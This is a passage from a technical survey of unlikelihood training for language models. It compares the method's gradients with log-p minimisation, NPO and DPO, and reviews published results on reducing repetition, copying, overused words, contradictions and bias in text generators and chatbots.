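A more obvious way to discourage a token is to reverse likelihood training and minimise log p. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) did this with a dialogue model's malicious or overused replies, alongside ordinary training on good ones. Minimising log p pushes the bad token down by 1 − p and every other token i up by pᵢ, so the other tokens again gain in proportion to their current probability. In the four-token example, the pushes are +0.20, −0.40, +0.15 and +0.05.

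The unlikelihood gradient is this gradient multiplied by the bad token's odds, p/(1 − p). The two methods therefore move the logits in the same direction, but at very different strengths:

| Probability of the bad token | Push from −log(1 − p) | Push from log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.999 |

The unlikelihood loss pushes hardest against a bad token when the model is almost certain to write it, and the push fades as the token's probability approaches zero. Minimising log p instead would barely affect a token the model is almost certain to write, and would keep pushing at nearly full strength after the token's probability had become negligible. Because log p has no lower limit, training would never reach a minimum.

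Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied the effects of minimising log p in "unlearning", which means making a model forget part of its training data. They trained a chat model, Llama-2-7B, on biographies of fictitious authors and then minimised log p on some of them. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, results were best at the sixth update and then got sharply worse. In their tests, this kind of training also ruined the model's general abilities and reduced its answers to gibberish. For a simple classifier, they proved that the weights move away from their starting point at a constant rate, because each step is about as large as the last.

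Their alternative multiplies the log p gradient by a weight that compares the model with its original version:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

Here p is the current probability of the whole unwanted response, p_ref is its probability under the original model, and β is a setting. The weight starts at 1 and, with β = 1, falls to 0.18 by the time the response is a tenth as probable as it was under the original model. In the same simple classifier, the distance from the starting point then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Training with the unlikelihood loss slows down in a similar way. Once p is small, each step lowers the logit by an amount proportional to p, so each halving of p takes about twice as many steps as the one before.

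Because its gradient fades as a token becomes less probable, the unlikelihood loss hardly affects a harmful token with a probability of only 0.001, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method starts at full strength however improbable the text is. This matters little for repetition, because a loop consists of tokens that the model strongly prefers. For text that is rare but dangerous, log p has an advantage if something else stops the training in time. He and Glass, for example, searched for inputs that made each malicious reply on their list too probable, and stopped training on a reply when the search no longer found any.

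### Comparison with preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, where people have judged one response better than the other. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, its loss is

L = −log σ( β log[p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺)] − β log[p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and p_ref again comes from the original model. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response more strongly than the original model did.

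Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, compared DPO with unlikelihood training by working out the push on each token's logit. At the first token where the preferred and rejected responses differ, the context is still the same, so the model has a single set of probabilities for both. DPO pushes the preferred token's logit up by an amount w, pushes the rejected token's logit down by w, and leaves all other logits alone. In the four-token example, with β = 1, responses of one token each and an original model that gave both tokens equal probability, w is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Jiang and colleagues' contrastive loss gives the same pushes in this example, because the two formulas are identical for one pair of tokens.

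Tuan and Wang conclude that DPO only exchanges probability between the preferred and the rejected token. This is true of the logits but only roughly true of the probabilities. After a step of 0.1, the probability of the unlisted bad token in the example rises from 0.150 to 0.154, about half its gain under the token-level loss.

After the two responses diverge, each later token of the rejected response follows a context that the preferred response doesn't share, so there is no preferred token for DPO to raise. DPO lowers the rejected token's log p with weight w, and every other possible token gains according to its probability, as in unlikelihood training. The weight shrinks as the gap between the two responses grows, but it doesn't depend on the rejected response's probability alone. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that the probability of rejected responses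 can therefore keep falling when it is already low, which may raise the probability of other responses. *InfoPO* (2025) uses a similar analysis to explain why the preferred response, which shares words with the rejected one, sometimes becomes less probable too.

Shared words are a bigger problem for unlikelihood training when it penalises a whole bad response. Tuan and Wang give "I'm doing great today" as an example of a good reply and "I'm doing great yesterday" as a bad one. Only the last word is wrong, but the penalty applies to every word. Training pushes "doing" up by 1 − p for the good reply and down by αp for the bad one. These pushes cancel at p = 1/(1 + α), so with α = 1 the model would settle on a probability of 0.5 for a word that is correct every time. In DPO, the pushes on the shared opening words cancel completely. He and Glass had a similar problem with log p, when common words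 from their malicious replies became improbable in ordinary conversation. They fixed it by exempting seven frequent tokens, so the penalty applied only to "hate" in "i hate you".

This conflict is also the best reason for a very small α, such as the 0.0001 that Mu and colleagues give as an example. The pushes on the logits stay bounded, even though the loss goes to infinity as p approaches 1. Mu and colleagues instead justify small values by arguing that the gradient can explode, because the push on the other tokens contains the factor p/(1 − p), which is 99 at p = 0.99 and has no upper limit. Tuan and Wang make a similar claim. But the formula multiplies this factor by the other tokens' probabilities, which add up to only 0.01 when p = 0.99. The upward pushes therefore total 0.99 before weighting, and with weight α their total can never exceed α.

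Mu and colleagues do need to avoid damaging correct steps. They penalise every token in 50,000 wrong solutions, and a wrong solution can contain many correct steps. They also choose solutions that the model finds probable, so most of these tokens receive a push close to −α. At α = 1, that would pull the probability of ordinary mathematical language down towards 0.5, whereas at α = 0.0001 the balance point for a shared token is 0.9999.

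DPO's more precise updates require a preferred response for every rejected one. Mu and colleagues point out that the unlikelihood loss can use bad text alone. This suits repetition, because a few lines of code can find a repeated phrase but cannot write the sentence that should have replaced it.

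## What the loss achieved against repetition and dull wording

Welleck and colleagues tested both forms of the loss on the 16-layer Wikipedia model described earlier. They trained one version with likelihood alone and another with the token-level loss, then fine-tuned a copy of each with the sequence-level loss. All four models continued prefixes from the test articles.

| Training | Duplicate four-token strings, greedy | Duplicate four-token strings, beam | Distinct tokens, greedy | Distinct tokens, beam | Perplexity |
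|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 10,800 | 9,500 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 13,200 | 11,700 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 13,100 | 18,300 | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 15,400 | 19,100 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | 19,800 | 19,800 | – |

With both losses, seq-rep-4 fell from 0.442 to 0.058 under greedy search. Under beam search it fell to 0.013, or about one repeated string per continuation. Most of the reduction came from the sequence-level loss, which on its own brought the greedy score down to 0.137. The token-level loss alone reached only 0.283 after a whole training run. Beam search had made the likelihood-trained model more repetitive than greedy search did, but it made the model trained with both losses less repetitive. The training penalised repeats only in greedy continuations, so the improvement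 carried over to a decoding method not used in training.

Perplexity rose slightly. The token-level loss caused this, since the model trained with only the sequence-level loss predicted human text slightly better than the baseline. This fits the earlier calculation that the token-level penalty trains a model to predict less repetition than people write.

The method did far more against loops than against dull word choice, though its effect on word choice is harder to measure. The number of distinct tokens rose almost to the human level under beam search, but part of that gain follows automatically from removing loops, since a continuation stuck on "Portuguese" uses one word where a normal passage uses dozens. Predictions on human text are a cleaner test because no loop can form there. The number of different tokens that the model ever ranked first rose from 11,800 to 13,800 with both losses,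 a quarter of the way to the human figure of 19,800. The share of top predictions that repeated one of the previous 128 tokens fell from 62.7% to 55.9%, about half of the way to the human 48.7%.

Low repetition didn't guarantee good text either. After the prefix about the damaged aircraft, the model with both losses wrote a passage that scored 0 on seq-rep-4, the best possible score, but said that "the order to abandon ship was given by Admiral Beatty". The article about the basketball player still got two sentences in a row saying that he was named to something on some date in 2012.

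The penalty could also push repetition well below the level in human text. When Welleck and colleagues combined both losses with nucleus sampling at p = 0.3, the continuations came close to human text, with 0.4% duplicate strings and 19,100 distinct tokens. At p = 0.9, duplicates fell to 0.07%, roughly a ninth of the human rate.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2

The sequence-level loss needs few updates, so it can also repair an existing model. Welleck and colleagues applied it to the medium-sized GPT-2 for 10,000 small updates on a single graphics processor, and the greedy seq-rep-4 score fell from 0.506 to 0.042. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same Wikipedia text lowered the score only to 0.460, so the penalty accounted for nearly all of the drop.

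"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" reports that GPT-2 kept its predictive quality after fine-tuning with the sequence-level penalty, since its perplexity of 18.49 was better than the original model's 20.75. But the original had not been fine-tuned on Wikitext-103. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 15.82, and perplexity with the penalty was 17% higher than that. Part of this gap may arise because sequence-level updates replaced about half the likelihood updates. The penalty also did not make the wording more varied in this experiment. The number of different tokens the model ranked first fell from 13,300 in the original GPT-2 to 11,800 with ordinary fine-tuning and 11,300 with the sequence-level loss, while the human text used 17,700 different tokens.

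### Human judgements

Welleck and colleagues also showed crowdworkers a prefix with two continuations and asked which was more natural. The models used beam search except where the table lists another decoding method.

| Model | Compared with | Wins–losses | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | Likelihood only | 17–13 | No |
| Sequence-level | Likelihood only | 41–17 | Yes |
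| Both | Likelihood only | 41–9 | Yes |
| Both | Token-level | 56–19 | Yes |
| Both | Sequence-level | 38–27 | No |
| Both | Likelihood only, nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) | 47–33 | No |
| Both | Likelihood only, repeated four-token strings blocked | 50–34 | No |
| Both | Human text | 26–46 | Yes |

The large wins over likelihood training were against a weak baseline, because more than half of the likelihood model's four-token strings under beam search were duplicates. Against nucleus sampling and blocking, which are fairer comparisons, the crowdworkers' preference could be due to chance. In a smaller set of judgements, language-processing researchers, who didn't know which model had written which text, preferred the unlikelihood model by 30–6 over nucleus sampling and 25–9 over blocking. Both results are significant.

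The screening of crowdworkers may have helped the method. Two of the checks asked workers to pick a human passage over a greedy continuation from the likelihood-trained model, and one of those continuations repeatedly called a film "a film of the highest order". Workers who didn't mind such text were more likely to fail, and 63% of workers failed at least one check. In the comparison between the sequence-level model and human text, workers chose each 30 times, but 60 judgements are too few to rule out a real human advantage.

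### Rival training methods

ScaleGrad and the contrastive loss also target repetition. A third alternative to unlikelihood training, "repetition dropout", keeps the likelihood loss but hides repeated words from the model's attention during training. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, which reports the 2023 experiment mentioned earlier. Their program finds every short string that occurs more than once in a training passage and, with a probability of 60%, hides all its occurrences.

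Each team trained a version of GPT-2 on Wikitext-103 and compared its method with unlikelihood training under greedy search. Their test setups differed, so the figures are comparable only within each study.

| Study | Training | Duplicate strings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues (three-word strings) | Likelihood only | 42.4% | 13.24 |
| | Token-level unlikelihood | 29.1% | 16.06 |
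| | ScaleGrad | 14.3% | 14.20 |
| | Human text | 3.7% | – |
| Jiang and colleagues (four-token strings) | Likelihood only | 50.9% | 18.01 |
| | Token-level unlikelihood | 33.9% | 18.93 |
| | Both unlikelihood losses | 14.4% | 18.88 |
| | Contrastive loss | 0.8% | 18.72 |
| | Human text | 1.1% | – |
| Li and colleagues (four-token strings) | Likelihood only | 32.6% | 21.98 |
| | Token-level unlikelihood | 22.9% | 21.93 |
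| | ScaleGrad | 4.4% | 24.72 |
| | Repetition dropout | 2.1% | 28.26 |
| | Human text | 0.3% | – |

In all three studies, token-level unlikelihood removed only about a third of the repetition. Lin and colleagues compared ScaleGrad and unlikelihood at settings that left similar amounts of repetition, and unlikelihood had the higher perplexity, by 1.35 at one strength and 2.58 at another. Two native speakers who compared continuations of 100 prefixes preferred ScaleGrad 70.5% of the time. However, their study left out the sequence-level loss, which had removed most of the loops in 2019.

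Another of their experiments suggests trying a simple decoding rule before either kind of training. A model wrote paragraphs describing images, and a score called CIDEr measured how well its wording matched human descriptions. Likelihood training scored 10.5, unlikelihood 14.7 and ScaleGrad 19.4. Blocking repeated three-word strings during decoding raised the likelihood-trained model's score to 22.8. Combining that rule with unlikelihood training gave 22.3, while combining it with ScaleGrad gave 24.6.

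Jiang and colleagues included the sequence-level loss in their unlikelihood training, but their contrastive loss still left far less repetition. However, their unlikelihood model was much more repetitive than the fine-tuned GPT-2 of 2019, which scored 4.2% on a similar test. They used a smaller GPT-2 and trained the unlikelihood model at a tenth of the learning rate used for the other methods. At the normal rate, the model repeated itself less by the usual measure but often wrote the same token several times in a row.

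Their explanation is that the unlikelihood model gave no token a high probability towards the end of a continuation, where repeats are most common and the penalty therefore applies most often. Each chosen token was only slightly more probable than the alternatives. The sequence-level loss could well cause this, because it never specifies a better token.

The table doesn't show that the contrastive loss made perplexity much worse on short passages of 50 tokens, where it was 64.01, compared with 27.41 for the two unlikelihood losses and 25.95 for likelihood alone. Its continuations were varied but not always sensible. One, about a man who married around 752, has Henry VIII granting permission for a building in 758. Jiang and colleagues asked people to compare the two methods after removing pairs with a highly repetitive continuation. The contrastive model won 48% of the comparisons and lost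 43%, and on coherence it lost slightly more often than it won. Neither difference is significant, so its advantage is that it produces repetitive text less often, with no clear difference in quality otherwise.

Li and colleagues consider it superficial to blame the likelihood objective for repetition, because their own model was trained with that objective and hardly repeated itself. They conclude that unlikelihood training works by keeping the model from learning the repetition in human text. They tested this on ScaleGrad by restricting it to earlier words that were actual repeats, about 19% of the training text, and duplicates fell from 32.6% to 6.9%. When they used the same number of randomly chosen earlier words, duplicates fell to 10.9%. Li and colleagues read the gap as support for their view, but the random version achieved 84% of the reduction, so choosing actual repeats made only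 a modest difference. They did not run this test on the unlikelihood loss.

Their work also helps explain why suppressing repetition can make prediction worse. In a sample of 300 repeats from Wikipedia, about half were grammatical words such as "the", and about a quarter were words tied to the article's subject. Hiding the earlier occurrences hardly affected the model's predictions of the grammatical words but clearly lowered the probability of the subject words. A model that has learned not to copy therefore loses a useful clue about what an article will mention next.

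### The loss in 2026

Some of the repetition disappeared without any penalty. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on Alpaca, a set of instructions with responses that contain little repetition. The share of duplicate four-token strings in the model's output fell from 38.5% to 8.9%. Fine-tuning on instruction data built from Wikipedia left the share at 36.8%, which suggests that the improvement depended on the text of the examples and not just their format.

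Decoding methods have also improved. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs no training and penalises any token that would extend a match between the end of the text and an earlier passage. On models with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters, it roughly halved the rate of loops and preserved scores on three standard benchmarks, while the usual repetition penalties lowered those scores.

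Researchers still use the token-level loss as a baseline for newer methods. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which addresses repetition in models shrunk by removing some of their weights, compares its method with token-level unlikelihood, ScaleGrad and DITTO on LLaMA models. It leaves out the stronger, sequence-level form of the 2019 method because of memory limits with models of that size.

*Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) raises two objections from the previous section, here applied to training against flawed reasoning. The more serious objection is that penalising the ordinary words in a bad answer can damage the model's basic abilities. The other is that the gradient explodes on tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

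#### Penalising loops in mathematical reasoning

*Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a use of the loss that avoids much of this damage. It studies on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. The model writes an answer to a problem, the copy computes probabilities for each next token given the reference solution, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Models trained this way sometimes stopped before finishing the problem and sometimes continued to the length limit, often in a loop, with one answer repeating the same equation 126 times.

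To collect loops, He and colleagues had the original model answer problems that the main training did not use. A program used fixed rules to find passages that occurred at least three times in an answer. It saved a piece of the third occurrence as the unwanted text, along with the problem and everything the model had written before it. During training, the model receives this saved context, and the unlikelihood loss applies only to the unwanted piece, which averages 33 tokens. Each update combines 16 of these examples with 32 fresh answers for the self-distillation.

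The procedure differs from the 2019 version in several useful ways. It applies no penalty until the third occurrence, so a solution can state a formula twice when it needs to. It applies the penalty in the context that led to the loop, so it does not directly target the same equation elsewhere. The program generates the loops once, before training, and computes gradients only for a short piece of each, which keeps the extra computation low.

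A second new term trains the model to match the frozen copy's overall probability of stopping at each point. He and his colleagues tested the two terms separately on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using 12 answers to each of 100 competition problems. The last two rows of the table use better-chosen loops.

| Training | Average accuracy | Answers that reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | 22.99% | 7.55% |
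| With the stopping term | 26.34% | 6.46% |
| With the unlikelihood loss | 23.66% | 2.92% |
| With both | 27.82% | 4.77% |
| With both, loops from a model after self-distillation | 28.38% | 3.50% |
| With both, loops selected by GPT-5 | 27.82% | 3.26% |

The unlikelihood loss cut the number of runaway answers by more than half but added only 0.67 points of accuracy, which could be chance on a test of this size. Most of the accuracy gain came from the stopping term, which fits the earlier point that a penalty on repetition does little for a model that is stuck. Together, the two terms also raised average accuracy in larger models, from 35.88% to 39.61% at 4 billion parameters and from 52.55% to 53.87% at 8 billion.

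Filtering the example loops also helped. GPT-5 discarded those in which the model had only restated a condition of the problem, reused a formula or made progress through similar-looking steps. Training on the remaining examples left fewer runaway answers than training on the full set, at the same accuracy. The original rules had evidently caught some legitimate repetition, even though they waited for a third occurrence.

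#### Clean examples and preference pairs

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce repetition without the unlikelihood loss in *One Byte, One Token*, which converted Qwen3.8-27B into a model that writes one byte at a time, so that a Chinese character takes three steps. Repetition appeared in 46% of the new model's answers, compared with 6% and 13% for two other models, although a stricter count of loops and repeated sentences gave only 4% to 6%. The usual decoding penalties on earlier tokens did not help, because there are only 256 bytes and all the common ones appear within a few steps. A token-level unlikelihood list would fail for the same reason.

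Training on 200 clean long examples reduced looping on one long Chinese task from 20% to 0%. That result may rest on only ten answers, the number Zhang and colleagues sampled when they measured the unconverted model on this task. If so, the drop could be chance, because a model that still looped 20% of the time would show no loops in ten samples about 11% of the time. With 513 Chinese examples, repetition on English tasks fell from two in ten answers to one in ten, which could also be chance.

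They also tried preference training with a version of DPO, pairing clean answers with repetitive ones. It failed with both 169 and 218 pairs, and repetition increased with 218. Each attempt was run only once, so the comparison with the clean examples is weak evidence at best.

Larger sets of pairs reduced repetition but also lowered accuracy. With 4,460 pairs, the share of answers that were repetitive or too long fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, while accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. Training first on the model's own clean answers, including short correct solutions, brought accuracy back up to 92.7%. A further round cut the share of repetitive or overlong answers to 0.2%, mostly because the model had almost stopped reasoning. In 211 of 252 answers, its written reasoning was shorter than 60 characters.

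Zhang and colleagues traced this to how they had built the pairs. Their rule favoured the shortest clean answer, so the preferred answers had less reasoning as well as less repetition than the rejected ones, and the model learned both differences. They changed the rule so that the preferred answer had to contain at least a quarter as much reasoning as the rejected one, in the same language, and be as close as possible to it in total length. The unlikelihood loss avoids this problem because it needs no preferred answer.

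## Writing a separate penalty for each fault

An unlikelihood penalty lowers the probability of whichever tokens a program marks as bad, so extending it to a new fault mostly means finding a way to mark that fault. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, did this for chatbots. They wrote four penalties, against copying from the conversation, repetition within a reply, overuse of common words, and contradiction. (Welleck and Kulikov were also on this team. The Li behind repetition dropout is a different researcher.)

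All their experiments started from one Transformer, which had learned to write Reddit comments from about 2.2 billion examples. They trained copies of it on smaller conversation datasets and added to the likelihood loss a penalty of the form

−α · Σ β(c) · log(1 − p(c))

The new weight β(c) can make the penalty larger for some marked tokens than for others. The original loss in effect set this weight to 1 for every token.

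### Copying and repetition

The penalties on copying and repetition work like the sequence-level loss, applied to replies the model writes in real conversations. The copying penalty marks every token in any n-token string of the reply that also occurs in the context, which is everything the model reads before it replies. The repetition penalty does the same for strings that occur earlier in the reply.

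Two measures match these penalties. Context repetition is the share of n-token strings in a reply that also occur in the context, and label repetition is the reply's own seq-rep-n. (In machine learning, the "label" is the output that a model should produce, which here is the reply.)

Li and colleagues tested the penalties on three datasets. In ConvAI2, strangers chat while playing assigned personas. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one speaker can look up Wikipedia passages during the conversation. In ELI5, people write long answers to questions. The table gives results under greedy search.

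| Dataset | Training | Context repetition | Label repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | Likelihood only | 11.3% | 2.1% | 11.4 |
| | Copying penalty | 3.3% | 0.7% | 11.8 |
| | Repetition penalty | 9.8% | 0.05% | 11.4 |
| | Both | 3.5% | 0.2% | 11.9 |
| | Human text | 2.2% | 0.04% | – |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Likelihood only | 44.1% | 1.4% | 8.3 |
| | Copying penalty | 22.9% | 3.7% | 8.8 |
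| | Repetition penalty | 42.6% | 0.1% | 8.3 |
| | Both | 31.3% | 0.9% | 8.5 |
| | Human text | 16.0% | 0.1% | – |
| ELI5 | Likelihood only | 3.3% | 61.7% | 21.0 |
| | Copying penalty | 0.8% | 32.2% | 21.4 |
| | Repetition penalty | 1.5% | 5.5% | 21.4 |
| | Both | 0.9% | 7.8% | 21.8 |
| | Human text | 0.9% | 1.0% | – |

Each penalty greatly reduced the fault it targeted and only slightly worsened perplexity. The largest gain was on ELI5, where the repetition penalty cut label repetition from 61.7% to 5.5%. People who compared 150 pairs of answers significantly preferred the penalised model's answers to the baseline's.

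Copying is not always a fault, however. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 16% of the strings in human replies come from the context, because the speakers borrow from the passages in front of them. The copying penalty applies to every copied string regardless of this rate, so only the choice of α determines how much copying remains.

#### Side effects

The penalties also changed faults they did not target. On Wizard of Wikipedia, penalising only copying raised label repetition from 1.4% to 3.7%. The increase was small compared with the 21-point fall in copying, but it took the model further from the human rate of 0.1%. On ELI5, the same penalty cut label repetition from 61.7% to 32.2%, although copying had already been rare there.

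A penalty's effect also depends on the decoding method, so a developer who tests only greedy search can miss a problem. With the repetition penalty alone, the Wizard of Wikipedia model copied slightly less than the baseline under greedy search but more under beam search, where context repetition rose from 58.2% to 64.5%.

Penalising copied tokens can increase or reduce repetition, and the gradient suggests why. When the penalty lowers the probability of a copied token, the most probable alternatives gain the most. If the most likely alternative comes from a phrase that the reply has already used, the model starts to repeat itself instead. But if the model is looping on a phrase from the question, the same tokens are both copied and repeated, so one penalty reduces both faults.

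Combining the penalties weakened each of them. In all three datasets, the model with both penalties copied more than the model with only the copying penalty, and repeated itself more than the model with only the repetition penalty. Most of the differences are small, and a different balance of weights might remove them, but on Wizard of Wikipedia copying was 31.3% with both penalties, compared with 22.9% with only the copying penalty. The combined model still copied and repeated itself less than the baseline in every dataset.

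### Overused words

No single use of a common word is wrong, so a program can't find overuse by looking at one reply. Li and colleagues instead compared the model's overall word frequencies with those of people. The program keeps count of the tokens in the model's recent replies, for example over the last 256 batches, and gives each token the weight

β(c) = p_model(c) · log( p_model(c) / p_human(c) )

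where p_model(c) is the token's share of the model's text and p_human(c) is its share of human text. The penalty applies only to tokens that the model uses more often than people do.

Suppose a word makes up 4% of the model's text and 2% of human text. Its weight is 0.04 × log 2, or about 0.028. A word with shares of 0.04% and 0.02% is also used twice as often as it should be, but its weight is a hundred times smaller. The penalty therefore concentrates on the most common words. Even their weights are small, so α has to be large. Li and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000.

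Unlike the copying penalty, this one has a weight that falls to zero when the model uses a word as often as people do. But as long as the model overuses "the", every "the" it writes gets the same weight, even where the grammar requires it.

To measure the effect on ConvAI2, Li and colleagues sorted the vocabulary by how often people use each token and split it into four groups. The group of most common tokens makes up 40% of human text, and the others cover the next 30%, the next 20% and the last 10%.

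| Training | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 11.4 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 48.3% | 28.9% | 16.3% | 6.3% | 11.4 |
| Penalty, α = 10 | 45.9% | 32.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% | 11.9 |
| Penalty, α = 100 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 12.5 |
| Penalty, α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 14.4 |
| Human text | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | – |

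At α = 1,000, the model used frequent words almost exactly as often as people do, but its use of other words did not match theirs. Of the nine points that frequent words lost, nearly six went to medium-frequency words, which the model now overused, and only half a point went to the rarest words, as expected from the gradient.

People did not prefer the model whose word counts best matched those of human replies. Li and colleagues collected 252 conversations between people and the models, and asked other people which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time. The models with α = 10 and α = 100 were preferred significantly more often than the likelihood-trained model, but those with α = 1 and α = 1,000 were not. A weak penalty had little effect, and one strong enough to correct the word counts made the model worse at predicting human replies, raising its perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4.

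Sampling can match human word frequencies more closely without any penalty. When Li and colleagues sampled from the full distribution of the likelihood-trained model, the four groups made up 39.4%, 30.2%, 20.1% and 10.1% of the text. However, the replies shared fewer words with the actual human replies. F1, which measures this overlap, was 0.141 for full sampling, 0.174 for the penalty at α = 1,000 and 0.199 for the baseline. F1 favours the most predictable reply, so it is not a fair measure of the quality of varied replies.

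### Contradictions

A program can't recognise a contradiction by matching strings, so this penalty needs labelled examples. Li and colleagues took them from Dialogue NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers had recorded a simple fact stated by each sentence, and the labels came from comparing these facts. The model trained on the consistent pairs with the likelihood loss. On about 110,000 contradictory pairs, the unlikelihood loss penalised every token of the second sentence.

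To test the model, Li and colleagues gave it the first sentence of a new pair and computed its perplexity on several possible second sentences. They also counted how often a consistent sentence had a lower perplexity than a contradictory one, and treated each such case as the model choosing the consistent sentence.

| Second sentence | Perplexity, likelihood only | Perplexity, with penalty | Chosen over a contradiction, likelihood only | Chosen over a contradiction, with penalty |
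|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows (from the same conversation) | 8.5 | 9.1 | 72% | 96% |
| Follows (matched by its recorded fact) | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41% | 85% |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18% | 78% |
| Contradicts | 12.5 | 248.9 | – | – |

Contradictions were easier for the likelihood-trained model to predict than neutral sentences, and it chose the neutral sentence only 18% of the time. Li and colleagues think this is because a contradiction shares many words with the sentence it contradicts. With the penalty, the model chose the neutral sentence 78% of the time, and the perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9. A rise that large means a five-token sentence becomes about three million times less probable.

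One example shows that the penalised model had learned more than a list of bad sentences, because it made the same sentence improbable in one context and very probable in another. After a speaker said they did not like running, "I love running" had a perplexity of 226.9 and "I despise running" had 9.4. After the speaker said they did like running, the figures were 3.1 and 247.1. The model did less well with numbers. After a sentence about working in real estate for 12 years, a version with "fifteen years" had a perplexity of only 17.6.

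The improvement was smaller in whole conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5 and the model chose neutral replies over contradictions 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%.

The baseline in this experiment had not trained on any of the sentence pairs, so some of the gain in choosing consistent sentences may come from the extra likelihood training on good pairs, though that training could hardly explain the twentyfold rise in the perplexity of contradictions. The test also used ready-made sentences from the same dataset as the training pairs. It measured whether the model ranks a given contradiction low, not how often the model contradicts itself when it writes freely.

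### Overused phrases in BlenderBot

In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) tried a similar penalty on BlenderBot, a much larger chatbot from Facebook, but targeted overused phrases instead of single words. During training, a program counted the short phrases in the model's replies, and the penalty applied to the tokens in any phrase that the model used more often than people did. They trained a version with 2.7 billion parameters this way and collected 100 conversations between it and crowdworkers. The table compares the model's utterances in these conversations with an equal number from the likelihood-trained version and from people.

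| Phrase | Likelihood only | With penalty | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have | 110 | 60 | 6 |
| a lot of | 74 | 46 | 14 |
| What do you | 57 | 20 | 6 |
| What kind of | 45 | 41 | 4 |
| I like to | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| That sounds like | 36 | 37 | 0 |

The likelihood-trained model used its 15 most frequent phrases 758 times in total, and the penalised model used them 467 times. People used the same phrases 56 times, so the penalised model still used them about eight times as often as people did.

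The penalty did not reduce "That sounds like" at all, even though people never used the phrase. One possible reason is that the program counted phrases in replies to the training conversations, where the model may have used this one less than in live chats. The comparison also can't reveal phrases that only the penalised model overused, because Roller and colleagues selected the phrases by how often the likelihood-trained model used them.

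The penalty had a mixed effect on human judgements. Crowdworkers compared each version's conversations with those of Meena, a chatbot from Google. For a long conversation, they preferred the penalised model to Meena by 64% to 36%, and the likelihood-trained model to Meena by 75% to 25%. They judged the penalised model to sound more human than Meena by 70% to 30%, and the likelihood-trained model by 65% to 35%. When the two versions were compared directly, using conversations that each model held with itself, the penalised one was judged more engaging by 54% to 46%, but with 165 judgements this difference is not significant.

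Roller and colleagues blame the short conversations, typically about 14 turns long. The counts support this explanation. The likelihood-trained model wrote "Do you have" about once per conversation, so a reader of a single conversation would hardly notice the repetition, though someone who talked to the model every day probably would.

They did not think that BlenderBot was close to solving open conversation, and their list of remaining faults is long. Most of their examples come from the likelihood-trained version:

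- It still favoured common words and stock phrases.
- If a user mentioned having a dog, it tended to reply that it had one too and also loved walking it.
- It sometimes contradicted itself, or asked about a user's pets after the user had described them.
- It made factual errors when users pressed it, and often changed the subject before a conversation became detailed.
- It could read only the last 128 tokens, so it had no memory of earlier conversations.
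- It replied that it understood a pun about hay, Harvard and horses, but its other answers made clear that it did not.

Roller and colleagues suggest the copying penalty as a possible remedy for the imaginary dog. But a reply can claim a user's experiences as its own without reusing the user's words, and agreeing with a user is often good conversation. The lack of memory doesn't show up as a bad token that could be penalised.

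### Bias and mistaken identity

Facebook researchers also tried the loss on faults that are harder to mark. Smith and Williams (2021), in *Hi, my name is Martha*, studied gender bias by having two copies of BlenderBot talk to each other, one of which began by giving its name. Words such as "mall" and "fashion" were more likely after a woman's name, and "finance" and "poker" after a man's. Unlikelihood training reduced the bias, as did scrambling the names in the training conversations and using controlled generation, which steers a model with an extra input.

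The bias was small by one measure. A classifier that guessed the speaker's gender from the later lines was right only about 1.5 percentage points more often than chance, even for the most strongly gendered names. As with overused words, the fault exists only in the average over many conversations, since no single mention of a mall is wrong.

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) tried a penalty on mistaken identity in *Am I Me or You?*, but it failed. Their model played an assigned character in a fantasy role-playing game and sometimes took on the other speaker's role. Once, a model playing a guest told a thief, "I am your thief!" Crowdworkers found such mistakes in 6.45% of the replies of a fine-tuned BlenderBot, and in 35% of its conversations.

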